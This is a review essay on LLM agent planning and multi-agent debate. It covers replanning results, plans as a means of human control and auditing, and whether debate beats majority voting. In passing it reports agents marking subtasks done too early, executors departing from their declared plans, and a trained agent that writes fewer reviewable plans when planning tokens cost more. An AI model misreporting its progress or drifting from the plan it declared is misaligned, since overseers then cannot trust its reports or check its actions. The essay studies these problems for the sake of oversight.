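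Zambrano and colleagues got a less favourable result for replanning. They took 158 web tasks that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts, and ran each planning method five times on every task. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that replanned at each step solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, and succeeded in 39% of its runs on those tasks. An agent with a fixed list of steps solved 5.7% at least once, and succeeded in 53% of its runs on those tasks. They conclude that fixed plans are more consistent, and report that the replanning agents often got stuck in loops or marked subtasks as done too early.

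Multiplying the two figures gives the overall success rate, which was about 3.7% with replanning and 3.0% with the fixed list. The fixed list was more consistent, but on a smaller set of tasks. A fixed plan written as a short narrative did better than either, at about 5.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning, because the replanning agent both planned and acted, while a separate executor carried out the fixed plans.

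Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, offer a way to make sense of these results. They define the advantage of a new plan as

A = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

where V is the future reward the agent can expect if it follows a given plan. An agent should replan only when A is greater than the cost, which consists of the extra tokens, the delay and the instability that comes from changing course. They model the instability as

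k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent replanning does little harm if the plans are good and a lot if they are poor. This might explain why it helped the specially trained planner of Erdogan and colleagues more than the untrained agents of Zambrano and colleagues, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

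Paglieri and colleagues had a model play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and explore graphs it could only partly see. Agents that planned every few steps did better than agents that planned at every step or never planned. In the graphs, the agent that planned at every step also doubled back the most.

When an agent revises a plan, the user's earlier approval may no longer cover what the agent does next. If a traveller approves "book a morning flight" and the planner changes it to "book an afternoon flight", the traveller hasn't approved the new booking. The software can request approval again after each revision, but an agent that replans after every action would then need approval as often as a ReAct loop that pauses at every step.

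A third option is a hierarchical plan, which fixes the main steps and leaves the details to workers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version in which the agent runs a ReAct loop inside each step. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which a lead agent passes steps to other agents that browse the web, run code or handle files. The lead agent can also pass a step to the user, for example when the other agents have failed.

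Workers can deal with small surprises without changing the plan, for example by trying another airline if the first has no seats. But the person has approved only the main steps, and the worker may have made many choices within each of them. A worker that concentrates on its own step can also cause trouble later, for instance by buying an outbound ticket so expensive that there is no money left for the return.

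Cost also influences which design developers choose. In a ReAct loop, the model reads a growing history before every action. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), which shares its title with an earlier post, describes planning agents as faster and cheaper because the large model only writes and revises the plan, while smaller models or plain code can handle the steps. In 2023, LangChain had named extra model calls as the main drawback of planning, since each step ran its own loop. So a developer may well choose to plan first for speed or cost rather than oversight.

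### The case for control

Mozannar and colleagues make one of the fullest arguments that plans give people control, though they present the benefits as hypotheses. They argue that a user who sees the plan early can clear up a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task, which is "significantly less costly than correcting it post hoc". The user may also know something the agent doesn't. If someone asks for a laptop charger, the agent may reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. The request is clear, but seeing the plan lets the user redirect the agent to the manufacturer.

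He and colleagues add that planning at the start gives users a "global understanding" of how the agent will carry out the task. Users get this overview before the agent has spent money or sent a message, so this is a natural point to ask for their approval. In Magentic-UI, the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan.

An overseer can also check the agent's actions against the plan, which Del Rosario and colleagues call a "clear, auditable artifact of the agent's intent". If a traveller has approved a plan with two bookings and the agent tries to make a third, the overseer can see that something is wrong without having to work out why. In a ReAct loop, the third booking would probably come with a thought that makes it sound sensible, and the overseer would have only the original request to judge it by. This is perhaps the best argument for planning first, because the overseer doesn't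 have to trust the agent's explanation of its actions.

Paglieri and colleagues provide some evidence that people can steer agents through plans. They trained a small model to write and follow its own plans, then had a person write plans for it instead, such as sheltering in a cave and sealing the entrance with a stone. With this help the agent collected diamonds, the last goal in Crafter, which it never managed alone. It followed human plans reliably only after reinforcement learning, so the control came from training as much as from having a plan. Training can also weaken that control. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent more heavily for planning tokens, it wrote fewer plans and played almost as well. A developer who wants to save money could therefore end up with a capable agent that gives people few plans to read or edit.

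The argument for control depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the agent follows its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that when a planner passes its plan to a general ReAct executor, nothing in the structure forces the executor to follow it. Some systems do enforce the plan in software, mainly for security.

The other assumption is that the reader can tell a good plan from a bad one. Plausible plans could mislead people into trusting an agent that was wrong, as He and colleagues found, and *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) argues that the plans people prefer are not necessarily the ones that help them. The plan format that works best for the executor may also be hard for the reader to check. When Gemini both wrote and carried out the fixed plans in tests by Zambrano and colleagues, it solved the most tasks with pseudocode. Many users would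 struggle to check pseudocode, which roughly imitates a computer program.

A reader may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan, even one written in plain language. Erdogan and colleagues' executor completed 37% of their web tasks without a plan. A similarly trained executor completed only 24% when given plans from a model they hadn't trained on those websites. The researchers think the plans confused the executor because they didn't match how the sites worked. A person who had never used the sites would have had little chance of noticing the mismatch.

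## Debate among copies of a model, and the claim that disagreement exposes errors

Someone who reads a plan or a search tree has to find its mistakes alone. In multi-agent debate, other copies of the model check for mistakes first, and the software can save everything they write. If a question has one right answer and two copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a person can use the disagreement to see where to look, even if they couldn't have answered the question themselves. How much this helps depends on why the copies disagree and why they stop disagreeing.

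### How a debate runs

Du and colleagues took their inspiration from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, a book that pictures a mind as many simple agents working together. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The software sends the same question to several copies of the model, and each copy answers without seeing the others.
2. The software gives each copy the full answers of the others, including their reasoning.
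3. Each copy writes a revised answer.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. The answer that the copies agree on becomes the final answer.

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, write the revision step as

xᵢ(t + 1) = U(q, xᵢ(t), X₋ᵢ(t))

where q is the question, xᵢ(t) is the response of copy i in round t, X₋ᵢ(t) is what the other copies wrote in that round, and U is another call to the model. They point out that nothing in this step makes a copy reply to any particular claim. It reads the other answers and writes a new one, which is closer to sharing answers than to debating them.

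Copies don't always end up agreeing, so many systems settle the answer another way. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists majority vote as the most common method (46.4%), ahead of unanimous agreement (20.6%). *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) also describes systems in which a judge decides, and reports that almost all systems stop after a fixed number of rounds.

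The wording of the revision prompt affects how long the copies disagree. One version shows a copy the other answers, then asks, "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". Another starts the request with "Using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". Du and colleagues found that the second wording made the copies more "stubborn". The copies took longer to agree and gave better final answers. The models were otherwise rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on instructions and human feedback.

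### Counting gems

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a school maths problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. Agent 2 gets this right on its first attempt, and Agent 1 on its third.

| Round | Agent 1's rubies | Agent 1's emeralds | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total |
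|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 × (40 − 35) = 10 | 225 | 595 |
| 2 | 140 | 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 | 560 | 595 |
| 3 | 140 | not mentioned | 595 | 595 |

In the first round, Agent 1 subtracted 35 from the emerald count instead of the ruby count, then guessed the number of rubies by trying values. The change in its answer from 225 to 560 is easy to follow. After reading Agent 2's solution, Agent 1 wrote that 175 − 35 is 140 and used that number. But it kept a version of its emerald mistake, which it now attributed to "the agent who found 225 gems", meaning itself.

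The change from 560 to 595 is harder to explain. Agent 1 wrote that it agreed there were 140 rubies and 595 gems. But the two agents already agreed about the rubies. They disagreed about the emeralds, which Agent 1's last reply doesn't mention. That reply is also the same, word for word, as the one Agent 2 wrote a round earlier. Agent 1 may have redone the sum and found its mistake, or it may have copied Agent 2's message, and the transcript doesn't show which.

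An objection can also be wrong even when the debate reaches the right answer. In another of the paper's problems, two agents counted the laundry in a hotel with 80 rooms. The first correctly found 15 pieces per room, and the second found 9. The first agent then wrote that the second had the right number per room but had multiplied by 9 instead of 15, when 9 was actually the second agent's number per room. The second agent accepted the correction, and both finished with the right total of 1,200. Someone who relied on the written objection would have misunderstood the second agent's mistake.

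In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why agents change their answers. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these again under three separate conditions: without seeing any other answer, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too.

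Of the 5,200 answers, 1,923 (37%) changed when the copy saw nothing from the others. Another 960 stayed the same in that condition but switched to another copy's answer when the copy saw the others' answers without their reasoning. Only 487 switched to another copy's answer solely when the copy could also read the reasoning, including 146 corrections and 166 new errors. Most of the changes therefore didn't need an argument. The rates differ widely between models, though. Without any outside input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

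### The results from 2023

With their usual three copies and two rounds, Du and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT's model from March 2023.

| Task | One copy | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | not applicable | 73.8% |

The two maths tasks are easy for current models, so the absolute scores matter little now. The arithmetic gain was large, but the four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could be chance, because the test used 100 problems and each score had a margin of error of almost four points. Researchers disagree about whether debate beats voting in general, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Debate Helps* that it often doesn't.

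Some of the arithmetic gain may have come from copies starting to show their working. In one example, a copy answered −244 for 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12 without showing any steps. After it saw another copy's steps, it wrote out its own and got the correct answer, −122.

For the biographies, ChatGPT compared each text with a list of known facts, so a false statement about anything else didn't lower the score. This matters because debate can spread such statements. In a debate about Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell for Unix, one agent credited him with its successor, bash, which Brian Fox wrote. The other agent hadn't mentioned bash in its first draft, but added the same false claim after reading the first agent's version.

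### What disagreement can tell a reader

A language model's stated confidence is often unreliable. When Du and colleagues asked the agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer. But when the underlying model was uncertain about a fact, its copies tended to give different answers. When all the copies gave the same answer, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. Du and colleagues suggest that "ease of persuasion" could therefore serve as a measure of confidence. If so, an overseer could use debate to detect uncertainty that the agents don't report.

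Disagreement can also lead to an answer that neither model started with. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute if the computer restarts 40% of the way through. The restart takes 20 minutes, and the download then starts over. ChatGPT did not count downloading the whole file again and answered 120 minutes. Bard left out the time before the restart and answered 100. After being given both solutions, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 minutes to get the correct answer, 160. Someone comparing the first two answers would have had a good chance of finding the same mistakes.

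Later work also examines how agents disagree. *DiscoUQ* (2026) has a model compare the reasoning of five agents to assess whether the two sides cite the same evidence, and whether they diverge in framing the question, midway through the reasoning, or only at the conclusion. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses patterns of disagreement to predict when human review of a content moderation decision might be useful. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) focuses on agents that reason alike but reach different conclusions, because their dispute may be about values. In that case, another round of debate might produce agreement without resolving the dispute.

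A more formal debate can leave a better record of objections and replies. Bao and colleagues add a stage in which each agent comments on every other agent's reasoning before any of them revises. With four agents, this produces 12 comments per revision, each with a known sender and recipient, although the recipient can still ignore the comment. On three sets of questions, adding this stage raised the agents' accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 points when the agents were told to debate without the comments.

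*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes stricter rules. Agents must declare which questions they can't answer, and their opponents can press them on these. If an agent retracts a claim, the software also updates the claims that depend on it. Points the debate doesn't settle go into the record as open questions. In the gem problem, rules like these would probably have forced Agent 1 to explain what happened to its 245 emeralds.

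### Critics that have to quote

Fact-checking researchers make the most direct case that debate improves explainability. *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024) proposes multi-agent debate for faithful and explainable fact-checking. In *ART* (2026), a supporter and an attacker argue over a claim before a judge. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two agents with different search tools gather evidence and debate. If they don't agree by the last round, a judge model decides, using the full debate and scores for the faithfulness and relevance of each agent's answers.

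In fact-checking, "faithful" usually means that the evidence supports the explanation. A clearer name for this is *evidence grounding*, since "faithful" can also mean that an explanation shows what produced the answer. A grounded explanation may not show this, because a model can reach a verdict for one reason and then find a good source that supports the verdict. Grounding still helps an overseer, who can check a source without knowing anything about the model.

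*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) applies the idea to scientific papers, looking for weaknesses that the papers' authors don't admit. It uses five critics, which concentrate on scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. The critics work separately so that they don't all settle on the same obvious complaint. Each complaint goes through four stages:

1. The critic makes a claim and supports it with a quotation from the paper.
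2. An advocate, playing the part of the paper's authors, replies.
3. The critic revises the claim or withdraws it.
4. A moderator rules on the claim and can ask for up to two narrower ones.

A final review then checks whether each surviving claim is in the right category and as serious as the critic made out.

One of the papers presented DDSP, a method for synthesising sound. A critic objected to the claim of "broad applicability" in its abstract because the experiments covered only singing and instruments playing one note at a time. The advocate replied that the paper presented wider use as a future direction, not a result. The critic then revised its claim, arguing that "high-fidelity generation" was misleading even within audio. A reader can see how the complaint changed and judge whether the reply addressed it.

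On 100 papers, 40.3% of the full system's complaints matched a weakness that reviewers or later papers had raised, compared with 22.5% for a single critic that went through the same five categories in one call. The full system found 36.1% of the known weaknesses, and the single critic found 32.6%. The full system cost about $2.40 per paper, compared with $0.08 for the single critic.

The gain seems to come mostly from giving the critics different jobs, and the debate itself may add little. When a single general critic went through the same four stages, 24.0% of its complaints matched, barely more than without a debate. The paper doesn't test five specialised critics without the advocate and the chance to revise, which would have settled the question.

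The quotations are also less reliable than the rules suggest. Only 61.6% of the debating critics' quotations appear word for word in the source papers, compared with 78.2% of the single critic's. The paper attributes this to debating critics combining passages from several sections into a paraphrase. That may be so, but the prompt tells critics never to invent a quote, and a reader who searches for a paraphrase won't find it. A simple text search could reject any quotation that isn't in the source paper.

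### When the disagreement disappears

When a debate ends in agreement, the final answers can hide an earlier disagreement that would have signalled an error. In another of Du and colleagues' problems, Courtney reports a concert audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. Agent 1 correctly divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40. Agent 2 took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. Agent 1 then wrote that Agent 2's answer was incorrect, but repeated Agent 2's calculation and also got 38.4. In the last round both agents rounded this to 38. A person who read only that round would have seen the two agents agree and missed the correct answer Agent 1 gave at the start.

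*From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents at first disagreed. By the third round, the agents had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%. Debate didn't necessarily cause all these errors, because the majority may have been wrong from the start. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked at groups of three agents that began with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous. In 73–83% of these cases, depending on the model, the group settled on the initial majority's answer.

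Agents can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that after an ordinary debate, about 5% of the agents that agreed on an answer gave no identifiable reasoning steps. The figure fell to 0.3% when each agent had to state a claim and a ground for it. Agent 1's last reply about the gems is close to this kind of agreement without reasoning.

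Disagreement in the text can mislead too. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 opinion questions with friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, the models strongly agreed in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet more than 90% of the models' final answers matched their initial ones. The instructions mostly determined the tone of the debate. Models may be more willing to change their answers on factual questions, since opinion questions have no correct answer. Even so, an overseer should be wary of treating a heated exchange as a sign of real doubt.

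The models' first answers are a better guide, since they write them before any pressure to agree or object. But comparing first answers can't reveal a mistake that every copy makes, and copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. Using different models may help. On 20 maths problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17, though 20 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

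### Better answers or better oversight

Qian distinguishes multi-agent debate, a way for models to improve their joint answer, from judged debate, a way for a judge to assess answers it may be unable to produce or check alone. Du and colleagues similarly distinguish their method from an earlier proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which people judge the debates.

In multi-agent debate, an agent can drop a correct objection and the result still counts as a success because all the agents now agree. In judged debate, each debater has a side to defend, which gives it a reason to keep pressing the objection until the judge has heard it, but also gives one debater a reason to defend a wrong answer.

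*Tree-of-Concerns* has features of both. Its critics and advocate have opposing roles, and a moderator decides between them. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays all these roles, so the results can't show whether the exchange would help a judge who knows less than the debaters.

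## The objection that voting, not debate, produces the gain

If a majority vote on the copies' first answers is as accurate as a debate, the discussion lengthens the record without improving accuracy. An overseer then has less reason to look in the discussion for an explanation of the answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) support this objection with experiments and a proof in *Debate or Vote*.

### Debates and votes on the same questions

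Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer questions from seven datasets. They took a majority vote on the first answers, then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds and took another vote. They tried three kinds of debate, in which each copy read all the other answers, each copy read only some of them, or a central copy combined the answers in every round. The table gives the average accuracy, with debates lasting two rounds.

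| Model | One copy | Vote on first answers | Debate, copies read all answers | Debate, copies read some answers | Debate, central copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 60.9% |

For Qwen, nearly all of the gap between the vote and the debates in which copies read everything comes from one dataset of simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Over the other six datasets the two were practically level, and on commonsense questions the debate was slightly ahead, with 85.7% against 83.0%. Debate rarely did much better than the vote and needed at least three times as many answers from the model, but these results don't show that it always does worse. With GPT-4, the best debates scored within about a percentage point of the vote on all four datasets tested. None of these models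 is a reasoning model.

Choi and colleagues also found that the way the software extracts the final answer from a copy's text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With the rules that Du and colleagues had used in 2023, which sometimes missed correct answers, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to write their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. Some of debate's early lead over voting may therefore have come from the extraction rules.

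### Belief as a set of counts

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues treat each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, and gives that answer 60% of the time. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it reads, regardless of the reasons given for it.

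Suppose an agent has a counts for the right answer out of n in total, so that its belief is p = a/n. It reads m answers from peers who also have a belief of p. On average, mp of those answers are right, so the agent's expected new belief is

E[p′] = (a + mp) / (n + m) = (np + mp) / (n + m) = p

The total n + m does not depend on the peers' answers, and a equals np by definition. A quantity like this is a *martingale*, which means its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

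If the agent with counts of 6 and 4 reads answers from two peers who also hold 0.6, it expects 1.2 more counts for the right answer, and (6 + 1.2)/12 = 0.6. The average stays the same even though the belief itself always moves:

| Peers' answers | Probability | Agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.36 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
| One right | 0.48 | 7/12 = 0.583 |
| Both wrong | 0.16 | 6/12 = 0.500 |

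In the full model the agent also counts its own last answer, which gives (6 + 1.8)/13, again 0.6.

A vote does better than this because it needs only two of the three agents to be right. If each is independently right 60% of the time, the vote is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). With more agents, the figure approaches 100% as long as the right answer is their most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely, voting lowers accuracy. Three agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct vote only 35.2% of the time.

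Voting after a debate doesn't help in this model. By then all three agents have added the same three answers to their counts, so their beliefs are correlated. In the example, a vote after one round would be right about 64.6% of the time, slightly less often than a vote at the start.

The proof assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that read everything meet this condition, but a group of strong and weak models usually doesn't. Even identical copies don't always behave as the theory predicts. On a sentence-completion dataset, the average accuracy of individual Qwen copies barely changed over five rounds, from 79.0% to 78.7%. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that stays level on average.

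Choi and colleagues then tested what would happen if debates never lost a correct answer. They used the answer key to freeze any copy that got a question right, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried using the majority answer instead. That improved the debates too, but the best of them averaged about 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

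### Whether the transcript explains the answer

If a vote on the first answers would have done as well as the debate, then it seems that the vote produced the result and that the discussion in the transcript doesn't explain it.

This argument is weak where it moves from average accuracy to individual answers. If a debate corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong, the score stays the same, but the debate still decided all twenty. For those questions, the transcript may well show what happened. The inference is safe only where the software takes the first vote and ignores the debate, or where the debate would have changed nothing.

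Even when discussion changes an agent's answer, the agent may have been swayed by how many peers gave the new answer rather than by their reasons. The count model assumes this but doesn't prove it. Experiments by Hao and colleagues suggest that it is often true, since only a small share of answer changes depended on seeing another copy's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that the reasons given in a debate can matter. They took correct and incorrect arguments from saved debates, removed every mention of an answer or option, and matched the arguments in length. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the model favoured the right answer more strongly after reading a correct argument than after reading an incorrect one. An agent that only counted answers couldn't have distinguished the two. So a transcript can contain text that influenced the result, although a reader can't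 assume that any particular argument did.

A vote is transparent in that anyone can recount the answers and see how they led to the group's answer. But the count doesn't show why each copy answered as it did, so an overseer who wants to know that has to read the separate chains of thought.

### Confidence and diversity

In the count model, every answer adds one count regardless of who gives it. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 10. They prove that if right answers come with higher confidence on average, the expected belief in the right answer rises. Suppose a right answer in the earlier example adds 1.5 counts and a wrong one 0.5. The agent's new belief is then 9/13, 7.5/12 or 6/11, and the average rises from 0.6 to about 0.64.

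The proof depends on confidence that tracks correctness, but language models tend to be overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train their agents to report high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and to use each other's confidence. The trained Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for a vote. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the training didn't include, they scored 35.0%, compared with 33.5% for a vote.

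These gains are small, and training and extra computation may explain part of them, since the vote used only five answers from an untrained model. In one comparison with Llama, agents trained to pick the best answer without any reward for accurate confidence scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 35.0% on GPQA, practically the same as the 89.0% and 35.2% scored with that reward.

Without such training, an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents grew more confident during debates even when they were wrong, and advised developers not to rely on agents' self-reports. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found that showing agents one another's confidence did not significantly change accuracy.

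Zhu and colleagues also tried starting with more varied answers, sampling ten instead of five and keeping the five that differed most. For Qwen, the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91%. With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2% on GSM8K and 36.1% on GPQA. Variety gives a debate a better start but doesn't change how agents update their beliefs, so the martingale result still holds for the debate that follows, and the agents still have to recognise the right answer when it is among the five.

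### Checking claims instead of counting them

Zhao and colleagues make this recognition the condition for debate to beat a vote. They write the gain from debating as

gain = H·R + N·I − V·L

H is the share of questions that the vote gets wrong although at least one agent has the right answer, and R is the fraction of these that the debate gets right. N is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is the fraction of these that the debate gets right. V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is the fraction of these that the debate gets wrong. A debate can therefore adopt many correct minority answers and still score lower than the vote if it gets enough of the vote's correct answers wrong.

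In their version of the count model, agents also check the proposed answers and add extra weight to those that hold up. This raises an agent's belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the agent's current belief in it. For the agent at 0.6, the share has to exceed 60%.

When both methods used 20 model outputs per question, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. These results are more favorable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues, but most of debate's lead over voting with Qwen3-4B comes from a single set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%.

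Zhao and colleagues also inserted messages supporting the right answer into debates that contained both right and wrong answers. Three such messages raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The gains varied widely between models, from 4 and 14 points for Qwen to 56 and 58 for OLMo. Because the researchers knew which answer to support, this test is stronger evidence that agents respond to support than that they check it. The test with answers removed from the arguments is better evidence of checking.

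Debate can improve the group's answer while removing correct answers from the discussion. In one test with four slightly altered versions of Qwen, the vote's accuracy rose from 72.3% before the debate to 76.3% after five rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%.

A second proof is more favorable to debate. As Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Hu and colleagues (2025) assume that a hidden concept, roughly an understanding of the problem, determines what each agent writes, and that once this concept is fixed, the question and earlier messages have no further effect. They also assume that at least one first response fits the correct concept better than any wrong one. Such a response raises the expected accuracy of the next round.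 Under some further conditions, the debate is more likely than the first vote to end with the right answer.

The two proofs start from different assumptions about how agents read each other's responses, so they don't contradict each other. Choi and colleagues assume that an agent adds each peer's response to a tally, while Hu and colleagues assume that it treats the response as evidence about the problem, so a single good response can outweigh several poor ones. Which proof applies depends on whether real agents can tell a good response from a poor one.

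Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, one leading agent answers alone and consults another only if the token probabilities in its answer suggest low confidence. This takes about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. It also avoids relying on the agent's stated confidence, but it gives an overseer no second opinion when the leading agent is confident and wrong.

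### Whether debate really underperforms

The rules of a debate may also explain why agents fail to use good evidence. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents told to win make misleading claims, while agents told to agree drop useful objections. They propose a collaborative debate in which two different models each try to supply what the other missed. The models must quote their evidence, concede correct points and look for flaws in their own claims. Software checks that the quotations match the source exactly, and a judge model gives the verdict.

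Chen and colleagues tested this mainly by having models find mistakes in text written by GPT-4. They scored the results out of 100, penalising missed mistakes more than false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the collaborative debate averaged 83.5, a debate that sought agreement 82.1, and a competitive one 62.1. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0. Voting levelled off at about 82, even with 28 model calls.

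So debate doesn't have to underperform, but its advantage was small and depended on the partner model. Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and a much weaker model scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfectly combining two different models would remove 18–77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task, but their debates achieved only a fraction of that reduction.

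### How often correct agents give way

Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles to study how agents influence each other. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents had to work out everyone's role from the players' statements. They discussed one player at a time, so the researchers could see when each agent changed its answer.

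The debates appeared to help a lot. In puzzles with four players, a vote on the agents' first answers solved 17.3%, and a vote after the debate solved 69.3%. With eight players, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%. But the debate also gave the agents many more chances to reason about each player than they had before the single initial vote. That initial vote was also a weak baseline. In the four-player puzzles, agents working alone solved 35.3% on average, about twice the share solved by the vote, possibly because weaker agents outvoted stronger ones.

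The agents were much better at keeping a correct majority answer than at leaving a wrong one. When they started in a correct majority, every model finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so in as few as 3.6%. These corrections were fairly rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

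Pitre and colleagues measured the same thing from the minority's side, using debates on finance, medicine, ethics and other subjects. A correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%, so it prevailed only about three times in ten. On ethical questions, it failed in 28.8% of debates and succeeded in 1.9%. Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three, and they suppressed correct minorities more.

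Overall, these debates still improved on the first majority, correcting a wrong majority in 20.7% of cases and replacing a right one with a wrong answer in 3.6%. Since correct minorities changed the result in only 5.8%, most of the corrections must have had another cause, such as new evidence or another attempt at the problem. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. An overseer might therefore learn more from what the agents looked up than from which agents persuaded the others.

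Pitre and colleagues also compared debates that succeeded with debates that failed. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, but the debaters agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Early agreement is therefore a useful warning sign, although language models assigned most of the labels. A program trained on patterns such as disagreement and changes of answer could predict early agreement one round ahead, but only 60% of its warnings were right.

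### Examining the step where agents diverge

If correct minorities often lose the argument, a system could compare the reasoning without asking the agents to persuade one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a method for this called AgentAuditor. It replaces the final vote with four steps:

1. The software splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
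2. It merges steps with nearly the same meaning into a tree. Agents that agree share a path, and the path splits where they diverge.
3. At each split, another language model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the better facts and logic.
4. The software follows that branch to the next split and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

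In the gem problem from 2023, one agent wrote that there were 40 rubies and the other wrote 140. The auditor would compare those two steps with the statement that there are 175 diamonds and 35 fewer rubies, without having to read either full solution. A debate could be just as narrow if the software had the agents argue only about the step where they diverged.

The auditor can also be swayed by the majority, because it may see how many agents support each branch. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong one. The branch with more support was right in some pairs and wrong in others, so the auditor couldn't succeed by always siding with the majority.

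When the majority was wrong and at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65.4% of cases on GSM8K and 81.8% on AMC, a set of competition maths problems. A majority vote recovers none of these answers by definition. When the agents had debated first, using AgentAuditor instead of a vote raised overall accuracy from 83.5% to 87.4% on GSM8K and from 19.3% to 24.7% on AMC. The gain on AMC was only 5.4 points despite the high recovery rate, probably because no agent had the right answer to most AMC problems. A language model that judged the agents' answers without the tree did no better than the vote on either dataset.

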